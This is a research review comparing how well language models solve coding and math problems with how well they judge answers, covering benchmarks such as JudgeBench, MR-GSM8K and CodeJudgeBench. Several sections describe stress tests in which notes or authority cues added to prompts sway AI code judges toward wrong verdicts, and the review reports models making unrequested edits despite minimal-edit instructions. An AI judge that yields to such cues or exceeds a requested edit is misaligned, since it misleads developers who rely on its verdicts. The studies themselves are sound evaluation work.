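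*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tries to distinguish debugging from rewriting. Its main set has 5,751 programs with one to four planted bugs, each on a single line. Recall is the share of bugs a model fixes, and precision is roughly the share of its edited lines that were necessary for the fixes. If a model fixes a one-line bug and unnecessarily changes four other lines, its precision is 20%.

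GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, on 76.1% and 75.7% of the programs. But Codex had a precision of 39.7% and Claude 71.8%, although the prompt asked both for minimal edits. Newer models differ in the same way on a smaller set with longer bugs:

| Model | Programs that passed the tests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 85.6% | 77.8% |
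| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 83.4% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fixed almost the same share of the bugs, and GPT-5.5 made more unnecessary changes, although it looks like a clearly better debugger when judged by pass rate.

When models could see the tests and error messages and try up to three times, they passed the tests more often, but their precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, the most precise of the agents, reached only about 50% precision.

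A model can find the fault and still have low precision if it also tidies up the rest of the program. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't asked for minimal edits, its precision fell by 40 points, which probably reflects its editing habits more than its ability to find faults. Recall has a related flaw. In a sample of answers that passed the tests but had imperfect recall, 70% were correct programs that had changed too much for the measure to recognize the fixes.

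The researchers examined a sample of answers to the benchmark that passed the tests and fixed every bug but contained unnecessary edits. They classed only 7.8% as full rewrites. In 66.8%, the model had changed other code that was already correct, perhaps because it wrongly suspected that code or just preferred a different style.

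## How well does skill at solving predict skill at judging?

Models that solve more problems are usually better judges. But a model's ability to solve a particular problem is a surprisingly weak sign that it will judge an answer to that problem correctly. The first finding is useful for choosing a judge, and the second for deciding when to rely on its verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not from code.

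### Two questions that can have different answers

Suppose three models solve 50%, 70% and 90% of a set of problems and give correct verdicts on 60%, 70% and 80% of them. The correlation between solving and judging across the models is 1. But each model might judge equally well on the problems it solves and the ones it doesn't, in which case knowing whether a given model solved a problem wouldn't help predict whether its verdict on that problem is correct.

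Two models can also be equally good at judging overall even though one solves more problems and each judges much better on the problems it can solve. For example, one model might solve half the problems, judge 90% of those correctly and 60% of the rest, and so judge 75% correctly overall. Another might solve 80% of the problems, judge 80% of those correctly and 55% of the rest, and also judge 75% correctly overall.

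Researchers have used two measures for a single model. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and judges one answer to each of the 100:

| | Judged correctly | Misjudged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Not solved | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The solve-to-judge gap is the share of solved problems that the model misjudges, here 12/80, or 15%. The correlation uses all four numbers. Counting each success as 1 and each failure as 0, it is

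$$r = \frac{68 \times 5 - 12 \times 15}{\sqrt{80 \times 20 \times 83 \times 17}} \approx 0.11.$$

The model correctly judges 85% of the problems it solves and 75% of those it doesn't, so solving a problem predicts slightly better judging. We can't infer this from the gap alone, which is the share of solved problems that the model misjudges. If the model had correctly judged 17 of the 20 unsolved problems, the gap would still be 15%, but the correlation between solving and judging would be zero.

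A low correlation can also result from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model solves 95 problems and judges 70 correctly. The correlation is highest if all 70 correct verdicts fall on solved problems and the model misjudges all five unsolved ones:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{70 \times 5 - 25 \times 0}{\sqrt{95 \times 5 \times 70 \times 30}} \approx 0.35.$$

If one of the 70 correct verdicts is on an unsolved problem instead of a solved one, the correlation drops to 0.25. A low correlation therefore proves little when a model solves nearly every problem.

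### Better solvers are usually better judges

To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times. When it answered a question correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs, 42 of them about code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if it contradicted itself, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%.

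Four models also answered the questions themselves. The table shows the percentage solved, followed by the percentage judged correctly:

| Model | All questions | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 → 64.3 | 60.7 → 66.1 | 88.1 → 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 → 56.9 | 63.3 → 69.6 | 66.7 → 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 → 56.6 | 58.9 → 75.0 | 73.8 → 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 → 47.1 | 37.5 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 26.2 |

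Tan and colleagues conclude that skill at solving and skill at judging are highly correlated. Over all the questions, the correlation across models is 0.99, but with only four models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The correlation is also weaker within subjects. On the math questions, GPT-4o ranked third at solving but first at judging, even though it had written the wrong answers itself. Prompting the judges to write their own answer before comparing the two candidates may have strengthened the correlation.

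A larger set of models gives a similar result. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured both abilities in 12 models on questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. The models solved between 46.9% and 83.7% of the questions and picked the right answer from a pair 60.0% to 81.6% of the time. The correlation between the two scores across the models is 0.90, but many of the models share a parent model, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence.

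Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *MR-GSM8K*. They collected 2,999 solutions to grade-school math problems, about half of them wrong, including 222 written as short programs. A judge had to mark each solution as correct or incorrect and, if it was incorrect, find the first wrong step and explain the error. GPT-4-Turbo, DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had similar scores for solving such problems, but scored 50.5, 29.8 and 23.5 as judges.

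However, the published results imply that the verdict makes up only 20% of this score, with 30% for locating the error and 50% for the explanation. If the models are scored only on their verdicts, by averaging their accuracy on correct solutions and their accuracy on wrong ones, the three get 80.7%, 73.7% and 62.5%. DeepSeek-v2's deficit shrinks from 21 points to 7, while Claude 3 Sonnet is still 18 points behind.

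The weighting also explains the study's claim that a small model can outdo one about 20 times its size. Phi-3-Mini scored 22.9 and Qwen1.5-72B scored 20.9, but Phi-3-Mini's verdicts were right 54.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for Qwen1.5-72B. Phi-3-Mini rejected almost every solution, and two of the three parts of the score count only wrong solutions, so it had more chances to earn points.

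Some models that specialize in math scored close to zero at judging, but these scores are weak evidence that skill at solving doesn't carry over. One of the models, MetaMath-70B, was right on 7.8% of one kind of solution and 0.3% of the other. A judge that always gave the same verdict would get 100% on one kind and 0% on the other, so MetaMath-70B must usually have failed to give a usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues observed that such models tended to go back to answering the math question. That is a serious defect in a judge, but we learn little from it about whether the model could recognize a wrong solution.

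Later models can still differ widely in judging skill. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B scored 55.6 on the same test and Mistral-7B scored 4.0. But the original comparison can't show that solving and judging are weakly linked in general, because it focused on models with nearly equal solving skill, where any difference in judging has to come from something else. Tan and colleagues compared models that solved between 40% and 65% of the questions, a range wide enough for solving skill to matter.

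### The few scores for code

The coding columns of the table cover only 42 pairs, so each pair is worth 2.4 percentage points. All four models solved more of these problems than they judged correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 27 of the 42 but judged only 11 pairs correctly, about as many as random guessing would. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that coding problems are harder to evaluate than math problems, on which all four models scored higher at judging than at solving. The strict scoring makes the comparison between solving and judging uncertain, but it applied to both subjects, so it doesn't explain the difference between coding and math.

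A few studies from earlier sections also measured both skills in several models. These correlations follow from the scores they published:

| Study | Judging task | Models or settings | Correlation with solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Pick the correct program from a pair | 4 | 0.79 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Find an input that breaks a program | 4 | 0.83 |
| Shi and colleagues | Make a faulty program fail | 4 | 0.87 |
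| Egashira and colleagues | Write tests that catch planted faults | 6 | 0.92 |

All four correlations are high, but each is based on very few points. With four models, even a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Two of the four points from Shi and colleagues are the same model with thinking on and off. Sinha and colleagues only estimated how many problems their models could solve. Tan and colleagues' task is the only one in which the model gives a verdict on finished programs. In the others, the model must write a test or find an input, so its score also depends on its skill at producing things.

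Many more models have been scored on judging code than on both judging and writing it. Tan and colleagues report judging scores on code for 15 models and settings, but solving rates for only four. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges of code without reporting how well any of them could write it. Combining studies adds a little evidence. Sinha and colleagues estimate that o3-mini was a slightly better solver than DeepSeek-R1 and a far better one than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three models rank in the same order as judges on Tan and colleagues' coding pairs, where o3-mini judged 100% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 92.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%.

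At least one model, DeepCoder-14B, is a clear exception. Extra training in coding made it about as good at writing code as o3-mini but barely improved it as a judge. So coding scores are a reasonable way to shortlist judges, but a developer who trains a model to write better code shouldn't assume it has also become a better judge.

### Does a model judge better where it can solve?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, looked at individual questions as well as whole models. They used 11 judges and 21 tasks: 14 subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, three sets of math word problems, and four sets of chatbot conversations. None was a coding task. For each task, three weaker models answered 100 questions. The judges answered the same questions and decided whether each weaker model's answer was right.

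Across the 11 models, better solvers generally judged better, although the trend was less clear for some of the conversations. Each judge also seemed to do much better on questions that it had solved. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on the MMLU-Pro questions it solved and 32.7 on the rest. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.)

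But this difference could arise even if the judge didn't use its own knowledge. The questions a strong model solves tend to be easy, so the weaker models usually get them right too. The judges were also biased toward accepting answers. On average, the share they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge that accepts nearly everything will do well on easy questions, where most answers are right, and badly on hard ones.

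To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. Let *G* record whether the judge solves a question, *J* whether its verdict is correct, and *A* whether the answer it is judging is right. Rescale each variable so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The best straight-line prediction of *G* from *A* is then the correlation between them multiplied by *A*, and the same goes for *J*. Subtracting these predictions leaves the parts of *G* and *J* that *A* doesn't account for:

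$$G' = G - r_{GA}A, \qquad J' = J - r_{JA}A.$$

The average of the product *G′J′* is

$$r_{GJ} - r_{GA}r_{JA} - r_{GA}r_{JA} + r_{GA}r_{JA} = r_{GJ} - r_{GA}r_{JA},$$

because the average of *A*² is 1. By the same reasoning, the variances of *G′* and *J′* are 1 − *r*²<sub>GA</sub> and 1 − *r*²<sub>JA</sub>. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the partial correlation:

$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

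Suppose solving and judging have a correlation of 0.40, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with *A*. The partial correlation controlling for *A* is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20, half the original figure. Since *A* has only two values, the calculation in effect compares verdicts separately among right answers and among wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues' main results cover 11 judges on MMLU-Pro, the math set GSM8K and conversations about writing. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 pairings of judge and dataset, and never reached 0.5. With the other math and conversation sets included, it was below 0.3 in 71 of 88 pairings.

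Some of these cases are less informative than others because the judge solved nearly every math problem, which leaves few unsolved problems for comparison. Mistral Medium 3 solved every problem in one set. Lin and colleagues report its correlation there as zero, but it is undefined because there were no unsolved problems.

The conversations have a different drawback, because both tasks are forms of judging. The solving task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and the judging task was to decide whether another model had chosen correctly.

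The study's best evidence comes from its 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, many of which the judges couldn't solve. The partial correlations there were between 0.13 and 0.29. Even these might exaggerate how much judges use their own solutions, because some questions are both harder to solve and harder to judge, and controlling for whether an answer is right removes only part of that effect.

### Judging against one's own answer

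Lin and colleagues then added the judge's own earlier answer to the prompt as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. They conclude that, with this method, a model's solving accuracy reliably predicts how well it judges.

Part of this rise follows from the method. A judge could simply accept answers that match its own and reject the rest. If its own answer is right, all its verdicts will be right. If its own answer is wrong, its verdict will be correct only when it is judging a different wrong answer. So when all the answers it judges are right, its verdicts are correct on exactly the questions it solved, and the correlation is 1 even though the judge has only compared answers.

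The results fit this explanation. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so two wrong answers often differ. The partial correlations there were only 0.41 to 0.59. The writing conversations have three options (the first reply, the second or a tie), so two wrong answers are more likely to match. On these conversations, 10 of the 11 judges had correlations between 0.67 and 0.93.

The method also made the judges better at identifying wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had solved, raising their F1 scores from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. But the judges did worse on questions they hadn't solved. Overall, the method helped on MMLU-Pro only if the judge could solve more than about half the questions.

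The correlation can therefore rise a lot even if judging barely improves. In the earlier example, the model correctly judged 68 of the 80 problems it had solved and 15 of the 20 it hadn't. Suppose that using its own answers changes these numbers to 78 and 6. The correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.74, but the total number of correct verdicts rises only from 83 to 84.

With programs, the judge would also have to recognize whether the candidate is equivalent to its own program, which models often get wrong.

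### Misjudging problems that a model can solve

Sun and colleagues introduced the solve-to-judge gap and measured it on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the science benchmark GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which tests programming. Each judge chose between a right and a wrong answer. Across the 12 models, the average gap ranged from 13.9% to 37.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the largest.

In one problem, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly, but as a judge it preferred a wrong answer that divided the 4 by 2 instead of doubling it, which gave the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. It criticized the correct answer for using (8, 2), the same point it had found when solving the problem.

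Random guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so the gap understates how often a model fails to apply its solving skill when judging. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always either recognized the right answer or guessed at random, a gap of 37.3% would mean that it guessed on about three quarters of the problems it could solve.

The gap also needs a comparison with the problems that a model can't solve. That figure follows from the published scores. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 52.7% of the problems, judged 66.3% of those correctly, and was right 62.1% of the time overall. If *x* is its accuracy on the unsolved problems,

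$$0.621 = 0.527 \times 0.663 + 0.473\,x,$$

so *x* is about 57%. The same calculation works for the other general-purpose models in the study:

| Model | Solved | Judging accuracy on solved problems | Judging accuracy on unsolved problems | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.7% | 66.3% | 57% | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.1% | 71.9% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 72.7% | 75.5% | 59% | 0.17 |
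| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.6% | 83.2% | 60% | 0.22 |

These correlations are close to the partial correlations Lin and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, although the judges in this study compared two answers instead of assessing one. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged correctly on 66% of the problems it had solved and about 68% of those it had not, so solving a problem gave it no advantage in judging.

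Failure to solve a problem only partly explains poor judging. Sun and colleagues see solving as the bottleneck because all 12 models judged better when the prompt included the correct answer, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rising from 60.0% to 82.6%. But that model judged poorly even on problems it could solve, partly because it didn't work out or use the solution while judging. Sun and colleagues also report that models solve problems less well when acting as judges.

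Their remedy was to train the two skills together. They required Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve each problem before judging it, and gave half the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. Here is how different rewards changed the gap and the model's accuracy on a broader test of judging:

| Reward | Solve-to-judge gap | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.3% | 56.7% |
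| Solving only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Judging only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding the model only for its solutions made it worse at judging. The broader test includes some Python problems, but the gap figures don't cover code.

Training may not explain all of the fall from 37.3% to 21.1%, because the prompts were also different. The untrained model's prompt listed qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, and didn't include an instruction to solve the problem first. The trained model's prompt included instructions to solve the problem and then judge correctness. The untrained model might also have had a smaller gap with the trained model's prompt. The differences between the three trained versions are better evidence that rewarding both skills helps.

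### Problem difficulty and the author of the answer

How closely skill at solving and skill at judging are related also depends on the problems in the test. *Variation in Verification* had 15 models write and judge answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, but not code. It measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models, each of which attempted every problem 64 times. Each judge then saw eight of each model's answers to every problem, four right and four wrong where possible.

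Over all the problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear in mathematics and general knowledge. On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40–50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard problems, which they solved 10–30% of the time, judging accuracy leveled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly rose with solving skill in the other two subjects. A study that uses mostly hard problems could therefore find almost no link between solving and judging, even across models that show a strong link on medium problems.

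Difficulty mainly affected how often judges accepted right answers, and had no consistent relationship with how often they rejected wrong ones. Judges often wrote their own solution for comparison, and if it was wrong, they could reject a right answer for disagreeing with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution, so failing to solve the problem was a major cause of these errors, but most had some other cause.

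That rate depended much more on which model wrote the answers. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models' wrong answers tended to be internally consistent. Some of the strong model's recorded errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make up a larger share of its errors because it has fewer. A judge's score on answers from last year's models may therefore overstate how well it would catch errors by this year's, even on the same problems.

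A weak generator can be more useful if its errors are easy to spot. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma 2 9B's success rate was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma 2 27B's. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

The strength of a link also depends on the labels researchers use. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write two answers to each question, choose the better one and state their confidence. The questions covered mathematics, facts and common sense, but not code. On average, the models' confidence was only about half a percentage point higher when their choice was right than when it was wrong, and it was lower in 21 of 52 combinations of model and benchmark.

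But a choice counted as "right" here if it agreed with the majority of three other models, which were unanimous only 53–75% of the time. The model's two answers might also both be correct or both be wrong, in which case its preference doesn't show whether it can recognize a correct answer. Woo and colleagues present the labels as a reference for comparing models, not as the truth, so their results are weak evidence about judging correctness.

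In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used answers with planted faults. The prompts were a mix of software engineering, mathematics and logic puzzles. Some answers were missing an essential detail. For example, a command to delete inactive users from a database might omit the condition that selects them, and so delete every user. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B each tried to improve the faulty answers, once with feedback that explained the fix and once without.

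Gemini 3 Flash then judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. In each pair, only the revision written with feedback had fixed the fault. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it had itself fixed the fault without feedback, and in 72.2% of the cases where it had needed feedback. Another model decided which revisions had fixed the fault, but its decisions agreed well with human annotators' decisions on a sample (a kappa of 0.81).

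A difference of 15.5 points implies a weak correlation, no more than 0.20, whatever the sizes of the two groups. The two tasks also overlap more than solving and judging usually do, since fixing a fault without feedback requires noticing it first.

Which model wrote the revisions also mattered here. When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own revisions of answers that it could fix only with feedback, it chose correctly just 54.4% of the time. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did barely better on the same revisions, at 54.6%.

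## Why do the two abilities come apart?

Models often misjudge answers to problems that they can solve. The cause may be their training, or the program they are judging may mislead them. They may also misread the problem, lose track of what the code does, or respond to features unrelated to correctness. Several of these could be true at once, and some of the gap may come from how researchers measure it.

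### Training mostly rewards writing

A language model first learns to predict text, including a great deal of code. Its later training in programming mostly rewards writing programs that pass tests, and far less of it involves judging code. If models judge code poorly because they have had little practice, a modest amount of training in judging should make them much better at it.

*Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* tested this with four open models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Five small generators each made ten attempts at 722 Java problems, and tests labeled the results. The judges trained on 19,484 of these programs, about 70% of them wrong, and learned to answer only 0 or 1. The researchers then tested them on programs for 145 other problems:

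| Judge | Kappa before training | Kappa after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Before training, the smallest model gave the same verdict on every program. After training, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B had a slightly higher kappa than the 0.54 of GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger model without this training.

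Gemma improved partly by becoming stricter. It accepted 78% of wrong programs before training and 15% afterwards, but it also rejected more of the correct ones. When most of the programs in a test are wrong, a stricter judge can get a higher kappa without becoming better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

Choosing among several attempts is a better test of judging, because a judge that only becomes stricter with every attempt still ranks the same one first. When the trained Qwen2.5 Coder 3B chose among ten attempts by the ordinary version of the same model, the success rate rose from 36.1% to 52.1%. A single attempt by the 32B model in the same family succeeded 48.7% of the time. Choosing the attempt with the highest average probability under the ordinary 3B model gave only 39.7%. The researchers didn't test an untrained judge on the same choice, so we don't know how much of the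 gain came from the training.

The trained judge still missed many faults. In a sample of wrong programs it accepted, the researchers attributed 60% of its mistakes to algorithmic errors it had overlooked. The training and test programs also came from the same five generators, so the judges may partly have learned to recognize those generators' mistakes.

There is less evidence that this kind of training helps large models. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained as judges didn't reliably beat general-purpose models at predicting which code developers would prefer. Judging correctness is a different task, but on CodeJudgeBench a 70B model trained as a judge also scored well below much smaller thinking models.

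### The program influences its judge

A program contains many hints about what its author meant it to do, such as the function's name, the comments and the overall structure. Program B from the first section loops over pairs of strings and compares their lengths, as a correct program might. A judge that recognizes the pattern and skims over `zip(s, s)` will accept it. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it misread the condition in the bracket-checking function.

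One way to test for this influence is to change how a program looks without changing what it does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) did so in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and found that the changes swayed every judge it tested. In one example, a judge correctly rejected a program, then accepted the same code once it came with a cue suggesting authority.

Judges also sometimes reject correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) gave models only correct reference solutions and asked whether each met its description. The models rejected some of them. A judge that read the intended behavior into the code would have accepted them all. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, 19% of the wrongful rejections came from misunderstanding what statements in the code did.

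The tendency to accept code also seems fairly easy to change, since training nearly eliminated it in Gemma. It looks more like a default than an inability to see faults, but removing it makes the model reject correct code more often.

Many judging prompts include an instruction to write a solution before assessing the candidate, which should make the judge more independent. But most of these prompts already contain the candidate, so it can influence the judge's own solution too. It is safer to have the model write its solution before it receives the candidate.

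### Misreading the problem twice

Suppose a model is asked for a program that checks whether any two strings in a list have the same length, and it misreads this as whether all of them do. Its program returns False for ["aa", "b", "dd"], where the right answer is True. If the same model then judges the program, it may misread the task in the same way and accept it. Running the program would then not reveal the error, because the model would treat False as the correct output.

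*SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) acknowledges this risk in systems where one model writes both the code and the tests, but doesn't measure it. It describes a suggestive result from an earlier system, CodeSIM, whose developers had a model write extra test cases twice and kept only those that appeared both times. If the model's mistakes had been independent, this should have removed most of the wrong tests. Instead, the system's success rate fell by 9.3 percentage points. The model may have repeated its mistakes, although these could have been errors in calculating the outputs rather than misreadings of the problem.

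If misreading a task the same way when writing and judging were a major cause of errors, models should be worse at judging their own programs than equally difficult programs by others. Gu and colleagues found no such effect in 2024, and the CodeJudgeBench results show no clear sign of one. This comparison would miss misreadings that most models share, but using a different model as the judge wouldn't help with those either.

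Shared misreadings also don't explain very well why a model misjudges problems that it can solve, because it has read those problems correctly at least once. They would make the model fail as a judge on the same problems that it fails to solve, which would narrow the solve-to-judge gap. They are still a good reason not to let a model approve its own work.

### Working out what the code does

A model can often write a loop by following a familiar pattern, but to judge someone else's loop it may have to track several variables over many steps, and one slip can change the verdict. Lee and Huang describe a program that should move each item in a list one place to the right. For [1, 2, 3] the correct output is [3, 1, 2], but the faulty program returned [2, 3, 1]. A model that traced the program without running it concluded that the output was correct.

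CodeSIM checked its plans and programs with imagined runs like this one, and SolidCoder adds real runs. Before planning a solution, the model lists inputs that might break a simple program. After writing the code, it traces one run without executing the program, then writes checks that the system executes. Since nobody has supplied the correct outputs, the checks test properties that any correct output must have. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original. The system keeps every check that a program fails and repeats it after each revision.

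With GPT-4o, SolidCoder solved 77.0% of 165 problems from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 72.7% for CodeSIM. Lee and Huang also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Part removed | Problems solved | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | |
| Listing difficult inputs before planning | 53.3% | 23.7 |
| Imagined run of the new code | 64.0% | 13.0 |
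| Checks of properties | 65.4% | 11.6 |
| Real runs | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Keeping failed checks | 70.3% | 6.7 |

The 7.9-point drop, or about 13 problems, is the most direct evidence because it appeared when GPT-4o's reasoning about the code replaced real runs. GPT-4o must have missed some faults that running the code would have exposed.

But other results in the table suggest that imagined runs are not the main problem. Removing the imagined run lowered the score more than removing the real ones, so tracing code without running it was useful even to a system that could run it. Thinking of difficult inputs mattered most, and a real run reveals a fault only if the input triggers it. The drops add up to 62.9 points, but the whole system scores only 34.6 points higher than GPT-4o answering directly, so the drops overlap and none of them measures one cause's share of the failures.

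The study measured how many problems the system solved, not how many verdicts were right. A real failure also gives the model something specific to fix, so part of the benefit may have come from better repairs. SolidCoder used about 50% more tokens than CodeSIM on these problems, and the extra computation may explain some of its gain.

SolidCoder also beat CodeSIM on the same problems with two models that had more training in reasoning than GPT-4o, by 4.2 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 3.0 points with Grok-4.1-Fast. More direct evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, whose judges often gave more accurate verdicts when they could run code.

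A model can also judge programs without tracing them. The small trained judges answer with a single digit, so they can't write out a program's execution, yet the best of them agreed moderately well with the tests. They probably recognize signs of common mistakes. This may be enough to catch an ordinary bug, but the algorithmic errors they missed are the kind that often require working through an example.

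### Cues unrelated to correctness

A judge can also respond to information that is irrelevant to whether a program works. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, added short notes to the prompts for the pairs in CodeJudgeBench, leaving the programs unchanged. Each note favored or at least distinguished the first program. One, for example, described it as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. The researchers tested two small open models with the correct program first and then with it second. Here are their accuracies on pairs of programs:

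| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct second | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Qwen3-4B, correct second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
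| Long and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

When the note praised the first program's tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose that program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. But even without a note, this model was barely better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 52.6% over the two orders. Qwen3-4B averaged 71.5% without a note and between 68.9% and 71.7% with these four notes. The notes changed its choice in many pairs but hardly changed its average accuracy.

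The notes also had more influence when judging was difficult. When the correct code repair came first, the "refined" note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 94.4% to 97.6% on easy repairs and from 43.0% to 61.6% on hard ones. When the correct repair came second, the same note lowered accuracy on hard repairs from 54.5% to 36.7%. Sensitivity to cues may therefore be largely a result of weak judging, since a judge that can't tell which program works will rely on whatever other information it has. Preferring a program described as corrected isn't clearly irrational, although here the description was false half the time.

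Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model, but these add no evidence. All 33 changes in its overall scores match Qwen3-4B's to the hundredth of a percentage point. With the "refined" note, for example, both models gain 9.22 points on pairs of programs and 9.60 on repairs. Two different models wouldn't produce such a match, so the GPT figures can't be independent measurements. The Qwen results have a weakness too, because the general Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of inputs.

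Mittal and colleagues tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made between two pieces of code, with about 500 choices each from code completion, requested edits and chat. The researchers added no notes and only swapped the order of the two candidates. On completions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer in 68.1% of the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, but its overall score was 55.6%. The overall scores seem to count a choice that changes with the order as wrong, which would mean that Claude changed its choice in about 18% of completion pairs. By the same calculation, the small judge Atla Selene 1 Mini changed its choice in about 70% of chat pairs.

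The two scores differed by 8 to 25 points for the general-purpose models, with one exception of 39 points, and by 10 to 45 points for the models trained as judges. So training a model to judge doesn't necessarily make it less sensitive to order.

Mittal and colleagues then had a model compare the candidates on qualities such as clarity and error handling, and used logistic regression to estimate how much weight developers and judges gave to each. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to explanations and less to details specific to the developer's problem. For completions, judges gave more weight to whether the code did what it was supposed to do and less to whether it was clear. Although this put them at odds with developers, it would help them judge correctness.

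### How much of the gap comes from measurement?

Tests of writing and judging use different prompts, and wording alone can change a model's answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example in which ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Checking this sum is no harder than computing it, so difficulty doesn't explain the inconsistency.

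Li and colleagues define generator-validator consistency as how often a model's verdict agrees with what it was asked to produce. A model that always approves its own answers would score 100% on a simple version of this test. To prevent that, the researchers asked for a right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others, or had the model choose between two options in random order. On six tasks, none of which involved code, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%. Guessing would give about 50%.

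They then trained Alpaca on its own consistent pairs of answers and verdicts, without telling it which answers were right. After three rounds, its consistency was 94.1%. On average it also got better at both answering and judging, so at least some of the original gap came from the model failing to use what it already knew.

But a model can become more consistent while its answers become less accurate. One task was to change a single number in an equation so that it gave a new result. Between the first and third rounds of training, Alpaca's consistency on this task rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5%.

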